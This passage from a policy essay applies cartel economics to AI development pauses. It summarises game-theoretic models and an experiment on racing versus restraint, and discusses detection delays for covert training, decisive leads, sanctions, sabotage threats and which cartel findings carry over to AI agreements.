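| Equal states, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any C | 1.4 |
| The leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equal states put C at 1, they race. If they put it at 5, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If they put it at 10, both pause without needing to trust each other. If one state is well ahead and C is 2, the leader pauses and its rival races.

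The game has one round, with no inspections and no punishment. In the base condition for restraint, a detection rate of zero always leads to cheating, so in this game only the danger deters the states. Uncertainty also makes racing less attractive, because neither state can be confident of winning an unpredictable contest, whereas in a cartel unpredictable demand makes it harder for firms to detect cheating.

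Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people are taking the danger more seriously. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns researchers, the public and new safety institutes. But their model depends on how governments rate the danger, and governments may rate it differently.

### When firms slow down without an agreement

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a contest in which two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g < 1. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits forever. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does, with α > β.

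Racing means moving at full speed. Pacing means keeping level with safety, at speed g, which carries no risk. When the yearly risk of disaster in a race is constant, the outcome depends on how it compares with two values:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\alpha$$

Suppose a firm's profit grows 10% a year from its own progress and shrinks 6% a year from its rival's progress, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two values are then 2% and 5%.

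- If the risk is below 2% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than the safety they give up.
- Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival always races.

The lower value is the point at which both firms prefer restraint to a race, which is equivalent to c > r in the base condition. The firms see each other's progress immediately, so a cheater gains no head start. Fudenberg and Koh show that grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer it, as long as the risk never rises above the upper value. This result requires no separate calculation of the detection rate.

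Faster safety research lowers both values, so firms have reason to pace at a lower level of danger. Patience affects the outcome only if the risk rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risk that comes later. In a cartel, by contrast, cooperation usually depends on patience.

Between the two values, much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by letting it catch up. This resembles the right to catch up after a breach, except that the leader chooses to let its rival catch up because it fears the disaster too.

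### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this kind of contest with 471 volunteers recruited online, 338 of whom were included in the main regressions. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step forward, or chose Unsafe, moved 1.5 steps and earned more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

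The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. In the 60% and 90% versions, both would have done much better by always choosing Safe, but participants still often chose Unsafe.

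Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% versions, with an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread) of −0.03. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version than in the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32, but the researchers added that version after seeing the first results.

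The clearest pattern came from exploratory analysis. A player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the opponent had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a different, preregistered analysis, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice (p = 0.048, versus 0.11 without it). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

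Players in the experiment could see each other's choices, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't test covert training or a shared catastrophe. It offers some evidence that people respond to a rival's risky choice by taking risks themselves, which would make the threat to resume a race more credible.

### A stock that rivals cannot see

Most economic models of firms that build capacity assume that rivals can see that capacity. But a government might discover a covert AI model only when its owner used it, and perhaps not even then.

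Fudenberg and Koh add hidden progress to their model by assuming that rivals see a firm's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that races in secret for L years gains a lead of L(1 − g) years of full-speed progress. Once its rival finds out, both race at the same top speed, so the lead never shrinks. The table uses the same rates as before and assumes that firms discount the future at 12% a year.

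| Yearly risk of disaster in a race | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None, since racing is worth more |
| 2.1% | 4 months |
| 2.5% | 21 months |
| 3% | 47 months |
| 5% or more | Any delay |

When the danger is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile, inspectors have to detect secret racing quickly. Above some higher level of danger, no inspections are needed, because racing in secret would make the cheater worse off. The firms could still race however short or long the detection delay is, since racing remains an equilibrium too.

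Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators embedded in each company, as Amodei has proposed. But in their framework, a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner releases it. In practice, a state could secretly use one for research or espionage, so the real problem may be harder than the table suggests.

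Slow information can have worse effects if disaster is likely and neither side trusts the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Only development is risky, so a firm that stops keeps its profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the gains. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

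They then suppose that each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection makes stopping stable again. In the cartel models used so far, a higher detection rate helps unless it brings more false alarms or costs too much, but here it can also give both firms a reason to delay.

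States also have more to lose from inspections than firms do. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security, but his model includes only the money spent on monitoring. Inspectors who could find a hidden AI model might also learn where a country's military data centres are, so a government might refuse inspections even if it intended to comply.

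Secrecy may make a pause easier to sustain if it keeps both states from knowing who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues base this conjecture on an earlier model of AI races and have not added it to their own model.

### Leads that grow or end the contest

The calculations so far leave out growth in the lead, which could happen if the covert model speeds up its owner's research. In the worked example, a lead that starts at 2 a month and grows by 0.5% a month forever is worth 396, and no detection rate below 100% deters a party from seeking it. If the lead instead grows by 10% a month for a year and then fades with a half-life of four months, it is worth about 65, and deterrence requires a detection rate of 16.5%, compared with 3.0% without the growth.

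Gan's model has this kind of acceleration. At the end of his capability scale, research is ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. At full speed, a country needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three to cover the second. A three-month lead could therefore mean a small capability gap early on and a very large one later. The four-month lag of open models was measured while development was less automated, so it may be a poor guide to that later period.

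Capability may not accelerate this much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns from adding computing power, which make it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. They also argue that rapid acceleration would raise the risk that the leader loses control of its systems and so fails to dominate anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's models do not include acceleration, since both firms have the same top speed.

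If a large enough lead ends the contest, punishment is useless once a cheater has won, as in Wiseman's model of firms that fight until one remains. Suppose a covert training run takes n months and, if nobody finds it, gives the cheater permanent dominance worth 20 a month. If inspectors find it in any month, including the last, the cheater gains nothing from it and everyone races, which is worth 6 a month to each party. Restraint is still worth 10 a month.

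| Length of covert run | Required detection rate per month |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.6% |
| 6 months | 18.5% |
| 1 month | 71.4% |

Inspectors would have to catch about seven runs in ten, compared with only about one in three of the longer runs for a permanent lead worth 2 a month. Greater patience hardly helps, as with any permanent lead. Drafters therefore need to estimate how close the parties are to a decisive lead and limit training before anyone gets near it.

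### Punishment and law outside the market

Firms in a cartel mostly punish each other through the market. States can also use sanctions, cyberattacks and military force. If sanctions reduce a caught cheater's payoff by an extra 4 a month for as long as the race lasts, the cheater loses twice as much when restraint ends. This halves the required detection rates in the worked example, from 3.0% to 1.5% and from 50.5% to 25.3%.

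Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a stronger version, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert means and turning to missile strikes only as a last resort. This could stop a run before it produced a decisive lead, which no price war could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves study but identify several weaknesses:

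- It works only if rivals already believe that the threats are serious.
- Projects may become too secure to sabotage, which would leave only missile strikes.
- Better algorithms and training spread across many sites would eventually make large data centres less necessary.
- A state could attack a data centre because of a mistaken belief about what was happening inside, and risk nuclear war.

The danger of mistakes matters most when inspectors are imperfect. In an earlier example, moderate monitoring had an 11% chance of causing at least one false alarm over a three-year pause. A compliant party can recover from unfair sanctions, but it might not recover from an unfair missile strike. The threat of force might deter cheating even if inspectors caught it less often, but they would need far stronger evidence before anyone used force.

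Governments can also openly sign detailed contracts and hire inspectors, while cartels usually can't because they have to hide from antitrust authorities. Gan's examples of agreements between rivals include American and Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, both of which he says relied on terms the parties could check. An open agreement makes it easier to share findings, hold deposits and agree in advance on the penalty for a breach.

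Antitrust law remains an obstacle for laboratories. If the danger is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper value, firms might slow down without an agreement, but below it they may need to reassure each other, which is legally riskier. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. A slowdown that reduced competition might do the same, even if the firms involved were sincere about safety.

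Governments can get around this by making the limits law, but a domestic law binds only one side. In one of Gan's simulations, a rule that capped the leading country's monthly risk made that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but made a catastrophe more likely overall, because the follower had time to catch up at a dangerous stage. Domestic limits therefore work better as a way to carry out an international agreement than as a substitute for one.

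### Which cartel results to use

| Cartel result | Use for AI | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must prefer restraint to a race | Carries over | Test the most tempted party, which may be the one that expects to win or the one that is behind |
| A stock that outlasts discovery weakens punishment | Carries over | Weights don't wear out, and know-how is hard to remove |
| Members compete on whatever the agreement leaves free | Carries over | Expect parties to build up chips under a cap on training alone |
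| False alarms raise the detection rate an agreement needs | Carries over | Count the damage to an innocent party, which is much greater if punishment includes force |
| The base condition for the detection rate | Needs changing | Include the shared danger, any growth of the lead and the chance that nobody ever finds the model |
| Price wars as punishment | Needs changing | Add sanctions and other penalties, and check that the others would still race if a race were very dangerous |
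| More frequent monitoring makes cooperation easier | Needs changing | Allow for the security cost of inspections and for parties that wait for others to stop first |
| Patient players can sustain almost any agreement | Don't use if a lead could be decisive | A patient cheater also values permanent dominance more |
| A firm produces less when its rival expands | Don't use | A government that falls behind may spend more |
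| The share of known cartels in which members cheated | Don't use as a forecast | The records miss cheating that nobody discovered, and most of the capacity in them was visible |
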